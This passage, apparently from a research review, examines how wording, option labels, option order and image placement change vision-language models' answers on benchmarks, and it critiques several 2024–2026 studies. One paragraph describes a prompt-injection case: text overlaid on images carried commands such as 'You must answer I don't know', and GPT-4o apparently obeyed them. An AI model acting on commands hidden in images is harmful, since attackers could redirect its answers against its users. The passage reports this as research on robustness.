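Here a score of 1 means that the answer always changed, as it should, and 0 means that it changed half the time. On NYU-Depth V2, the score for antonyms was −0.34, so the models kept their original answer on about two thirds of the questions even though the reworded questions asked for the opposite. Antonyms produced worse results than negations, although the questions with antonyms usually read naturally. Some of the negated questions are awkward English ("Which animal has not longer fur?"), which might explain part of the failure on those questions.

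The models' accuracy was about 74% on the original pairs of pictures and 66% on the exchanged ones, so their score of zero for exchanged pictures doesn't mean that they were guessing. Because half the answers stayed the same after the exchange, the models must have been right about both versions of only about 45% of the questions.

Schmalfuss and colleagues argue that leaving these prompts out would make VLMs look more robust than they are. But an average over all 11 changes could give similar scores to a model that ignores the question and always answers "Left" and to one that understands each question but sometimes answers wrongly because of its phrasing.

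### Differences between the 22 models

The published scores for individual models mostly use this combined average. On it, consistency in the InternVL2 family rose with size, from 0.31 for the 1B model to 0.71 for the 40B model, the highest of the 22 models. However, size mattered less than family. InternVL2 2B scored 0.46, close to the 0.51 of LLaVA-1.5 13B.

PARC also introduces a reliability score, which combines accuracy with how certain the model is:

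$$\text{reliability} = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{certainty}$$

The researchers measure certainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible options designed to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. Certainty is 1 if the set has a single option and 0 if it includes every option. For questions with two options, an accuracy of 0.8 and a certainty of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.3. For questions with more options, they adjust the formula so that guessing still scores 0.

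Reliability is a useful summary of performance, but it doesn't measure prompt sensitivity. A model that gives the same answers under every wording and gets half of them right has a reliability of zero. Schmalfuss and colleagues nevertheless use it to conclude that larger models in a family are less prompt-sensitive, and that sensitivity depends on training data. Reliability rises with the amount of training data from LLaVA-1.5 (1.2 million examples) through LLaVA-1.6 and Cambrian to InternVL2 (probably over 50 million), while models trained on more than a billion loosely filtered examples from the web do worse than Cambrian. This evidence is suggestive, but the families also differ in other ways, and better data could raise accuracy without making answers more stable.

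One of the worst results is an artefact of scoring. A version of CogVLM trained to locate objects had a corrected accuracy of −0.15, well below guessing. When the researchers instead counted the option with the highest internal score as the model's answer, its accuracy rose to 0.35, about the same as that of related models. The model could often identify the right option but didn't write it in a form that the software recognised. The change in scoring barely affected most other models' results.

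### Promptception and its 61 prompts

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) changed the instructions around the question but not the question itself. They wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories and tested eight open-weight VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 questions about single images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 university-level questions) and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos). They tested two of the open-weight models only on MMStar, and for MVBench they tested the proprietary models on questions about only 100 of the videos.

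The baseline prompt puts the question first, then the options, then the instruction "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts change the layout, misspell the instruction, ask for step-by-step reasoning, offer a $100 tip or assign the model a role.

To score the replies, software looked for an option letter in each one, and GPT-4o mini interpreted those in which the software found none. In a manual check on two models, the extracted letter matched a human reading more than 99% of the time. On MMStar, repeated runs of the open-weight models had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so run-to-run noise explains little of the variation in their accuracy.

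The paper reports accuracy deviations of up to 15%, but its detailed results include much larger gaps. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on MMStar ranged from 20.1% to 63.1%. The lowest score came from a prompt that told the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes, and the highest from one that let it write freely before giving its answer. Neither prompt means the same as the baseline, so the 43-point gap is almost no evidence about prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

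### Are proprietary models more sensitive?

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing, and suggest this is because they follow instructions more closely. This claim can be checked using the published accuracies for seven prompts that differ only in layout. These prompts use the baseline's instruction word for word but change the option labels, add headings such as "Question:" or move the instruction. In the table, the spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of these seven prompts on MMStar, and the last two columns compare other prompts with the baseline. All values are in percentage points.

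| Model | Spread over seven layouts | Told to be a careless student | Allowed to write before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 1.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Molmo 7B | 1.8 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 3.0 | −12.6 | −4.4 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 1.2 | −0.4 | −3.0 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 1.6 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
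| GPT-4o | 2.4 | −25.2 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.5 | −31.4 | +11.6 |

The proprietary models stand out in the last two columns but not in the first. When told to be careless, Gemini scored below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. A model can score below chance consistently only if it identifies the right answer at least some of the time and avoids it, so Gemini's low score comes from following an odd instruction. Most of the open-weight models performed almost as before, but they look steady only because they did not follow the prompt's instructions.

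On MMMU-Pro, the same seven layouts gave spreads of 0.6 to 3.2 points for the open-weight models, 2.9 for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. The average spread over both benchmarks is about two points for open-weight models and three for proprietary ones. A one-point difference between two small groups is weak evidence that proprietary models are more sensitive to layout. Chance alone would typically produce a spread of a little over a point across seven layouts if any two of them gave different marks on 100 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, with neither layout favoured systematically.

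Three of the prompts make essentially the same request in short, medium and long forms, and end with the same answer instruction. Across these three, MMStar scores varied by 0.9 points for GPT-4o, 1.4 for Gemini and between 0.6 and 3.6 for the open-weight models. The proprietary models were therefore no more sensitive to prompt length than the open-weight ones.

Ismithdeen and colleagues tried to address this problem by sorting their prompts into positive, neutral and negative groups. GPT-4o and Gemini varied more in all three. However, each group still mixes prompts that let a model reason with prompts that demand an immediate answer, and this difference affects these two models most. In many prompts, the researchers also worded the answer instruction differently for proprietary and open-weight models.

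The clearest cases of real brittleness are in open-weight models. Telling InternVL2.5 1B that it was a seasoned politician, which is irrelevant to the pictures, reduced its accuracy on MMStar from 50.0% to 28.7%, but did not reduce GPT-4o's. Adding the meaningless string "(A/A/A/A)" to the end of the baseline prompt reduced Molmo's accuracy from 55.9% to 35.4%, while no other model lost more than 1.6 points.

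Some prompts add false information, such as a claim that option C has been correct for 70% of similar questions. This claim lowered InternVL2.5 8B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 49.5% to 40.9% and Qwen2-VL's from 45.8% to 40.9%. A person might reasonably give such a hint some weight, so the drop measures how easily a model is misled.

Ismithdeen and colleagues also give advice on writing prompts, some of it stronger than their results justify. They warn, for example, that poor spelling and grammar hurt open-weight models. On MMStar, the four prompts with a misspelt, scrambled, capitalised or badly punctuated instruction lowered the smallest model's score by up to 3.9 points, but no other open-weight model lost more than 2.6 and some improved slightly. Typos did more damage in *Brittlebench*, where they were in the question itself.

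### Labels and punctuation

Rosenthal and colleagues found far larger effects from changing only the option labels and the punctuation around them. For each of seven VLMs and five datasets, they compared the average accuracy under each type of label or punctuation with the model's average over all 48 formats. The differences ranged from −59 to +20 points for Phi-3.5, from −48 to +28 for LLaVA-1.5 and from −18 to +11 for LLaVA-OneVision. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the average for Qwen2.5-VL and within 1 point for Gemma 3.

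Labels and the marks next to them had the largest effects. The choice of a comma, a semicolon or a line break between options made little difference.

These changes also altered the rankings. On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge dataset, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first when the answer options changed from lowercase letters in double brackets on separate lines to capital letters followed by dots and separated by commas. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats. No model was clearly the best across formats on that dataset and one other. But Qwen2.5-VL consistently ranked first on two datasets, and the rankings hardly changed on HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images.

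Part of the effect comes from answers that the scorer couldn't accept. The researchers limited each reply to the few tokens needed for a label and measured how often it matched one of the allowed labels. For LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, this share fell to 0% when numbers replaced letters, so their accuracy had to be zero regardless of how well they processed the image. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL always gave an allowed label and had the most stable accuracy. Hua and colleagues found a similar scoring problem in text-only tests.

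Unreadable answers explain only part of the variation in accuracy. The share of answers that were allowed labels varied less across models and datasets than accuracy did, so format must also have changed which option some models chose. But the largest numbers in this study come mostly from older models that didn't reliably follow the instruction to give a label, so they're a poor measure of how often a change of punctuation affects what a VLM recognizes in a picture.

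The results also help explain why *Promptception* found such small layout effects. Its prompts kept the letters A to D as labels, and its scorer could interpret badly formatted replies.

### Remedies borrowed from text-only models

Rosenthal and colleagues tested three existing remedies and concluded that none of them adequately removes the effects of format.

- PriDe is the correction for label preferences that Zheng and colleagues designed for text-only models.
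- Position-invariant accuracy, a method for VLMs, leaves the answers alone and adjusts the accuracy score. It compares how often the model chose each option correctly with how often it chose that option at all.
- A cloze prompt leaves the options out. The researchers give the model only the question and calculate how probable it finds the text of each option, adjusted for length.

PriDe and position-invariant accuracy both target a fairly steady preference for certain options. Changing the format can also make a model reply with something that isn't a label, or change how well it matches labels to their contents, and correcting for a preference offers no obvious way to undo these effects. Both methods also need every question to have the same number of options, which isn't the case in many VLM datasets.

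A cloze prompt avoids the problem because it lists no options and so has no option labels or separators to vary. But it also changes the task. A question such as "Which of these best describes the picture?" is hard to answer without the choices, and the most probable phrase isn't always the one the model would choose from a list.

The researchers' reference method averages over all 48 formats and every rotation of the options, which takes 192 runs for a question with four options. It gives a fairer benchmark score, but it takes far too much computation for ordinary use and doesn't make any single answer more stable.

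### Questions that flip under small changes

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, counted how often individual questions get more than one answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answers yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" It also switches to no if the original picture is shifted two pixels to the left, with the pixels pushed off the left edge reappearing on the right. The probabilities in this example change substantially, so the model wasn't simply undecided between yes and no.

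The researchers had a language model rephrase each question and separately translated the questions into 11 languages. They also made 27 altered versions of each picture, using small shifts, slight cropping or padding, mild rescaling, rotations of 30 degrees and short overlaid text. A question counts as stable only if the model being tested gives the same answer to every version.

On NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about natural photographs, rephrasing changed Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answer at least once for fewer than 40% of questions. This rate is per question across several versions, so it isn't directly comparable with PARC's rates, which are per pair.

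For the altered pictures, the study gives both kinds of rate:

| Model | Altered pictures that changed the answer | Questions with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 36% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9% | 52% |

If each of the 27 versions had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 86% of questions would flip at least once. Only 36% did, so the flips are concentrated on a minority of fragile questions.

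Questions that get different answers when rephrased also tend to get different answers when the picture is changed. If the two kinds of stability were unrelated, and each held for 60% of questions, only 36% would be stable under both. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, about half were. This overlap suggests that some instability arises because the question is hard for the model, so any small disturbance can change the answer.

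Shifting the picture also changed the answers of larger proprietary models. On the first 560 pictures in NaturalBench, it changed at least one answer for 19% of questions with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, about the same as for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

The study also reports that GPT-4o's answers to 93% of questions flipped under at least one change. Nearly all of that comes from the overlaid text, which included commands such as "You must answer 'I don't know'". GPT-4o apparently treated these as instructions. Rosenfeld and colleagues rightly point out the security risk, since an attacker could hide commands in a picture. But as with the careless student in *Promptception*, the model is responding to what the added text means, so the 93% doesn't measure sensitivity to harmless changes.

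### Are stable answers more likely to be right?

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that VLMs are right much more often on questions where their answers are stable. They could also use the stability of small open-weight models' answers to predict which questions a large proprietary model would get right.

The first finding follows partly from how stability is measured. If a model answers yes to some versions of a question and no to others, some of those answers must be wrong. Its accuracy on unstable yes/no questions will therefore tend to be mediocre, and a model that does well overall must get most of its correct answers from the stable ones. The prediction from one model to another is more informative, because the measure does not guarantee that questions on which a small model is unstable will be hard for a different model. The most likely explanation is that the same questions are difficult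 for both models.

This result is compatible with earlier work that seems to point the other way. In *MM-R3*, Chou and colleagues tested VLMs with rephrased questions, restyled pictures and pictures with the relevant part covered. Rosenfeld and colleagues summarise the study as finding that consistency often diverged from accuracy. That finding compares models, while the result above compares questions. Within one model, the questions with stable answers can be the easy ones, even though the most accurate model isn't the most consistent. LLaVA-1.5 7B, the oldest model in the table above, had the most stable answers under changes to the picture. A model's answers can be stable because it identifies what is in the picture correctly or because it keeps giving the same default answer.

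Users can reasonably check a VLM's answer by asking the same question in several ways. Disagreement among the answers is a strong warning that the model may be wrong, but agreement is less reassuring because a VLM can misread a picture the same way each time.

### From older to newer models

Researchers had already shown in 2024 that VLMs react to wording. Besides *MM-R3*, Ismithdeen and colleagues cite *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024), in which Dumpala and colleagues showed that VLMs that write answers respond to changes in both vocabulary and meaning. The later studies give a clearer idea of how large the effect is and what causes it.

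The studies mostly agree where they measure comparable things. Prompt changes that preserve the meaning usually move average accuracy by only a few points, except for formats that lead a model to give unreadable answers. These changes affect considerably more individual answers than the averages suggest. The effect isn't limited to multiple-choice tests, since *ROBORMBENCH* also found it in robot reward models.

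It's less clear whether newer VLMs are more stable. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL handled format changes that badly disrupted LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, which suggests that better instruction-following removes much of that problem. But models in the Qwen2.5-VL family changed many of their answers when researchers rephrased the question or moved the picture by a few pixels. Reliable formatting and stable answers therefore seem to be separate problems, and improving one may not improve the other.

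The evidence also doesn't cover current systems. The most recent proprietary models in PARC, *Promptception* and the studies by Rosenthal, Rosenfeld and their colleagues are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these four studies tested a Claude model or Qwen3-VL. *Promptception* found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer more accurately when they can write out their reasoning, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that their answers would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

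## Option order, image order and input layout in vision-language models

The order of the answer options affects both VLMs and text-only models, and a VLM's answer can also depend on where the image appears in the prompt. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested option order in both kinds of model with the same procedure. They repeated each multiple-choice question with its options reordered until the model chose a wrong answer or they had tried every order (24 orders for four options). A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order. They took the label with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer.

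Eleven text-only models answered questions from five tests, and 13 VLMs answered picture questions from four other tests. The last column of the table is the every-order score divided by the accuracy in the original order.

| Model | Test | Correct in original order | Correct in every order | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (text-only) | MMLU | 40.9% | 6.2% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B (text-only) | MMLU | 52.2% | 18.3% | 35% |
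| GPT-3.5 (text-only) | MMLU | 64.8% | 40.4% | 62% |
| LLaVA 7B | A-OKVQA | 52.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 46.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | A-OKVQA | 81.3% | 36.2% | 45% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | A-OKVQA | 77.9% | 55.4% | 71% |
| Emu2-Chat | A-OKVQA | 81.9% | 63.7% | 78% |

On all four picture tests, the VLMs lost between 14 and 53 percentage points, so a picture in the prompt doesn't prevent this sensitivity. These results can't show whether VLMs or language models are more sensitive, because the two kinds of model were given different tests.

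### Below chance, but on which test?

Zong and colleagues stress that many models fell below random chance, which they set at 25% for four options. Half of the 52 VLM results did so. But 25% is what a guesser scores on one order, and these models had to be right on all of them. Someone who guesses afresh each time gets *n* orders right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n$$

A model that guesses at random among four options has about a 4 in 10^15 chance of answering a question correctly in all 24 orders. A model that always answers "A" does no better, because the correct answer isn't always at A. Llama 2 13B answered 18.3% of the questions correctly in all 24 orders, which is far better than guessing.

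CircularEval, the scoring rule of the VLM benchmark MMBench, is a milder version of the same idea. It requires a correct answer in every cyclic shift of the options, not in every order. Random guessing would get all four shifts of a four-option question right 0.4% of the time. Zong and colleagues also applied this rule to text-only models on MMLU, so the three ways of scoring can be compared directly.

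| Scoring rule | Orders per question | Fresh guess each time | Always "A" | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 25% | about 25% | 40.9% | 64.8% |
| CircularEval | 4 | 0.4% | 0% | 27.3% | 58.2% |
| Every order | 24 | almost 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 40.4% |

Requiring a correct answer in every order tested also magnifies rare mistakes. A model with an independent 98% chance of being right in each order would score 92% on CircularEval and 62% if it had to be right in all 24 orders. An MMBench score under CircularEval is therefore not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

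Some results are below chance even when chance is calculated for answering correctly in both orders. With the A-OKVQA questions cut to two options, LLaVA 7B scored 63.6% in the original order but answered only 12.9% correctly in both orders. Random guessing, done separately for each order, would get 25%. On at least half of the questions, LLaVA was right in one order and wrong in the other, which with two options means it chose the same label both times.

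A few of the published numbers can't all be correct. The text-only model MPT-7B scores 3.5% when it must answer correctly in all 24 option orders, but only 2.4% on CircularEval, which requires correct answers in just four of those orders. Small differences between models in this study therefore deserve little weight.

### Does position bias explain the drops?

Zong and colleagues argue that a preference for certain answer positions doesn't fully explain models' sensitivity to option order, because the arrangement of the wrong options matters too. They measured accuracy with the correct answer at A on every question, then at B, C and D. InstructBLIP 13B scored between 72.8% and 80.4% on A-OKVQA in these tests, but 55.4% when it had to answer a question correctly in every order to get credit. In one of their examples, a Llama model correctly chose D, then switched to A when the researchers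 swapped the contents of A and B and left D unchanged.

However, a simple position bias could produce that example. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the score of whichever option is at A. Based on content alone, the correct option scores 2.0, one tempting wrong option scores 1.7 and the other two score 0. With the correct option at D and the tempting one at B, the model chooses correctly. If the tempting option moves to A, its score rises to 2.2 and the model chooses it, although the correct option is still at D. The average accuracy for each position can hide many such cases.

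A fixed preference for certain labels probably doesn't cause most of the drop, because PriDe, which removes such a preference, helped little. With PriDe, the share of MMLU questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly in every option order rose only from 18.3% to 19.3%, and Vicuna 13B's share rose from 26.3% to 27.7%. The preference apparently changes from question to question, so a single average correction can't remove it. The choice of labels also matters. The orders that misled Llama 2 13B with capital letters were often the ones that misled it with lowercase letters (a correlation of 0.76), but much less often the ones that misled it with Roman numerals (0.36).

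Zong and colleagues tested three other remedies on VLMs. For InstructBLIP 13B, which scored 77.9% on A-OKVQA in the original order, the results were:

- 60.3% with a majority vote over all orders;
- 70.8% when they kept the answer in which the model was most confident in any order;
- 46.0% with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias by giving it empty options such as "N/A" and then corrects for it.

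The calibrated model did worse than the uncorrected one, which answered 55.4% of questions correctly in every order. Voting across orders helps when the model finds the right answer in most of them, but hurts when it was right only because of the original order. Voting slightly improved some of the stronger text-only models, including Llama 2 70B.

Training on shuffled options worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the text-only Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge training questions, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. After training on the original order, the model answered 51.4% of test questions correctly in their original order and 15.0% correctly in every order. After training on shuffled options, those figures were 67.6% and 47.7%. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of question. The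 researchers didn't repeat the experiment on a VLM.

### Harder questions and reversed labels

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) examined how selection bias in VLMs depends on question difficulty. In each question, the model sees a picture of a bird, dog, car, aircraft, dish or wild species and must pick the matching description from four options. They set the difficulty by how similar the wrong descriptions are to the right one, as measured by the text encoder of the contrastive model CLIP. For a picture of a yellow-headed blackbird, the wrong options describe subjects such as vehicles or food at the easy level, other birds at the medium level and very similar blackbirds at the hard level.

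The test listed the labels either from A to D or from D to A, to distinguish token bias from position bias. On the hard bird questions, in both orders, LLaVA-1.5 13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct, which indicates token bias. InternVL2.5 8B favoured A only slightly. Qwen2.5-VL 3B showed both biases, although the paper's text and one of its captions differ on whether it favoured A or C in the normal list.

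The researchers conclude that selection bias grows with difficulty, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's account of uncertainty in text-only models would predict. The accuracies fit this pattern less clearly. The table gives the results for dog breeds when the options don't name the breed, with the normal list first and the reversed list second.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100% / 100% | 93.5% / 93.8% | 64.0% / 59.8% |
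| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% / 70.3% | 93.0% / 64.8% | 58.0% / 43.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 100% / 100% | 86.7% / 89.8% | 56.8% / 55.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 99.8% / 93.5% | 64.5% / 50.3% | 34.7% / 33.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL 3B lost about 30 points on the easy questions, where it had made no mistakes with the normal list. A slight preference for a label shouldn't make a model confuse a dog with a vehicle. The model may have found the right line but given the wrong letter, because lists nearly always start with A. If so, it failed to match labels to contents, which is a separate problem from the bias that settles close decisions. For LLaVA, the gap almost disappears on the hard questions, but only because its accuracy is already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its preference for A still shows in how often it picks each letter.

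### Correcting the bias in the scores

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no retraining. They estimate a model's bias in two ways: from its average probabilities for A to D on questions without meaningful content, and from its average probabilities on a random 10% of the real questions. They subtract the mean from each set of four numbers and average the two sets to get a bias vector, *B*. The model's four option scores, *L*, then become

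$$L' = L - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{\,c - \tau}}\, B, \qquad c = \max(L) - \text{mean}(L)$$

The quantity *c* measures how far the top option is above the average, so the correction is weaker when the model is confident. By default, α is 1 and τ is 2.

This correction is cautious. Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1. When *c* is 2, the multiplier is 0.5, so A loses 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.3 relative to the others. If the bias were a fixed multiplier on probability, as PriDe assumes, the full correction would be ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. The default settings always change the gap between two options by less than 0.9, so the method can reverse only fairly close decisions.

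LLaVA-1.5 13B evidently made many of those. Its accuracy on medium dog questions that named the breeds rose from 45.0% to 66.3%, its largest gain, and it didn't get worse on any of the 20 reported question sets. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.8 points, so the stronger model had little to gain. These accuracies are for the normal list, and they can rise without the answers becoming more stable when the options move. The second estimate of bias also relies on the correct answers being spread evenly over A to D, as they are in this benchmark. If C were correct more often, the method would treat a preference for C as an error.

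### Option order in 2026

More recently, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in more VLMs. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, they evaluated 14 models on MMMU, CVQA and MMBench and found that answers depended on both the order of the options and the order of image and text. They also examined whether remedies designed for text work for questions about images, though Zong and colleagues' results with voting and calibration had already suggested that these wouldn't be enough.

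Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that were available in May 2026. They presented each question in six orders and measured the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once. The table shows three of the several kinds of content they shuffled. The figures for answer options appear to come from two text-only tests, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, so they describe how VLMs handle text. "Mixed content" means a sequence of text passages and pictures that a model must use to answer a question.

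| Model | Answer options | Several pictures | Mixed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 26% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 29% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67% | 58% | 71% |

Stronger models changed their answers less often, but none of the 18 was completely stable. The figures for mixed content are less certain, because another language model judged the free-text answers. In a check on Gemini models, flip rates based on the judge's verdicts were 5 to 11 points higher than those based on direct comparison with the correct answers.

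Paruchuri and colleagues also measured how often two Gemini models changed their answers when the option order stayed the same, by repeating the same order six times at temperature zero. On MMLU-Pro, option order accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the answer changes, and the rest were noise. The table therefore overstates the effect of order. This share of noise is much larger than most studies of prompt sensitivity assume.

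When the options were shuffled, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate was about 29% on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. Pictures may make answers less stable, but the MathVision problems may also be harder.

The researchers then tried a prompt that has the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 30% to 18% on a medical test in text but stayed at 29% on MathVision, and they conclude that the remedy doesn't transfer from text to pictures. However, they shuffled passages of evidence on the medical test and answer options on MathVision. When they shuffled the options on text questions, the prompt also made almost no difference (10% to 9% on MMLU-Pro and 6% to 7% on CommonsenseQA), so it may not help with option order in general, with or without a picture. The prompt didn't help the smaller Gemini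 3 Flash even on the medical test, where its flip rate rose from 26% to 30%.

### Picture before or after the question

In a typical backbone, each position draws only on the positions before it, so the input order determines whether the model can use the image while processing the question or the question while processing the image. Several VLMs do much worse with the question first, even though that order could help the model pick out the relevant parts of the image.

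*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) compares placing the image before the question and its options with placing it after them, changing nothing else. It uses three benchmarks, including RealWorldQA, which contains everyday scenes, and AI2D, which contains diagrams.

| Model | Benchmark | Picture first | Question first | Gap in points |
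|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | MMStar | 61.6% | 35.5% | 26.1 |
| InternVL2 8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 38.2% | 23.6 |
| InternVL2 8B | AI2D | 83.6% | 64.5% | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMStar | 62.1% | 45.3% | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8% | 60.0% | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | AI2D | 84.5% | 69.3% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MMStar | 63.9% | 44.9% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6% | 65.5% | 6.1 |
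| Qwen3-VL 8B | AI2D | 88.0% | 78.5% | 9.5 |

Putting the image after the question has some of the largest effects of any layout change in recent VLMs. Without an image, Qwen2.5-VL scored 26.6% on MMStar and 59.3% on AI2D. Adding the image before the question raised those scores by about 36 and 25 points, but putting it after the question lost 47% of that gain on MMStar and 60% on AI2D. By comparison, the seven text layouts in *Promptception* changed accuracy on MMStar by no more than four points.

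Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers compared the model's scores for the possible answers, but one prompt ends with a list of options and the other with a picture. A model may be less likely to name an option right after a picture, as Liu and Chu's text-only results with different prompt endings also suggest. Letting the models write out their answers would show how much of the gap remains.

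### Repairing the weaker order

Gupta and Gandelsman reduced the gap with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the question it is about to answer. The method needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers the question in both orders, which gives two sets of probabilities for the options, $p_{\text{IF}}$ with the picture first and $p_{\text{QF}}$ with the question first.
2. The software calculates the difference between them, $\sum_y p_{\text{IF}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{IF}}(y)}{p_{\text{QF}}(y)}$, which is zero when they are identical.
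3. A small update to some layers of the backbone moves the question-first probabilities towards the picture-first ones, which serve as a fixed target for that step.
4. The software recalculates both sets and repeats the update, for a total of three to five steps depending on the model. It restores the original weights before the next question.

On MMStar, this raised InternVL2's question-first accuracy from 35.5% to 61.5%, almost exactly its picture-first accuracy. Question-first accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4 to 26 points. Treating both orders as equally reliable worked much less well, reaching 45.3% for InternVL2 on MMStar.

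The method has limited practical value because it requires building the picture-first prompt, which already gives 61.6% accuracy with no training. Picture-first accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the model can process the question-first prompt correctly after a small adjustment.

To find where processing of the two orders diverges, Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching. Copying internal values from the picture-first run into the question-first run had almost no effect in early layers but sharply restored accuracy in a band of middle layers. They describe the failure as confined to that band, but their training results fit this description less well. Retraining any of six five-layer blocks in InternVL2, ranging from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, brought question-first accuracy on MMStar to between 60.7% and 61.7%. Updating early layers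 also changes the input to later ones, so improving accuracy by retraining a block doesn't show that the failure arises there. Patching has a similar limit, because the picture-first values may already encode much of the answer by the middle layers, and copying them would copy that answer too.

### Pictures in the middle of a text

*Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the same VLM can give very different answers depending on whether the picture is at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters*, found that VLMs give more weight to material near the beginning and end of a prompt, so a picture in the middle, where real documents often have them, may get less.

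*Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* attributes VLMs' preference for picture-first prompts largely to training data, where that order is the most common. Its remedy runs one prompt with the picture first and another with the picture last, then uses the first run to adjust the token scores of the second. Like test-time training, this treats the picture-first answer as more reliable, but it does not change the model's weights.

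Putting the picture first may not be best for every task. For multi-step questions, *Image First or Text First?* (2024) found that matching the order of pictures and text to the order of the reasoning mattered more than whether the picture or the text came first. If a problem states a rule, shows a diagram and then asks for a calculation, moving the diagram to the top could separate it from the step that uses it.

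Newer models are still sensitive to input order. *OMHBench* (2025), a benchmark whose questions require combining three types of input, tested Gemini 3 Flash with those inputs in all six possible orders. On the kind of question most affected, accuracy varied by 12.5 points, and the variation was smaller on the others. Because of this sensitivity, the researchers randomised the order in their main tests.

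### The order of several pictures

When a prompt contains several pictures, the usual one-way processing treats them unequally. The model can use the first picture while processing the third, but not the other way round. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, address this with a method called SoFt Attention. Attention is the calculation by which each position draws on others. The method blends the usual one-way attention between pictures with a version in which every picture can draw on every other:

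$$A = (1 - \lambda)\, A_{\text{one-way}} + \lambda\, A_{\text{two-way}}$$

When λ is 0, the model works as before, and raising λ makes it treat the images more equally. The method needs no retraining, and its developers report that it reduces position bias and improves reasoning. It changes how the backbone processes images, so users who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't apply it.

The effect of image order is hard to measure because moving the images can change the meaning of the question. For example, the correct answer to "What is different in the second image?" changes when the images are reordered. Paruchuri and colleagues removed questions and options that referred to an image's position, which eliminated 52 of the 70 questions they had taken from Mantis-Eval, a test with several images per question. Researchers who don't check for such questions could easily mistake correct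 changes in a model's answers for instability.

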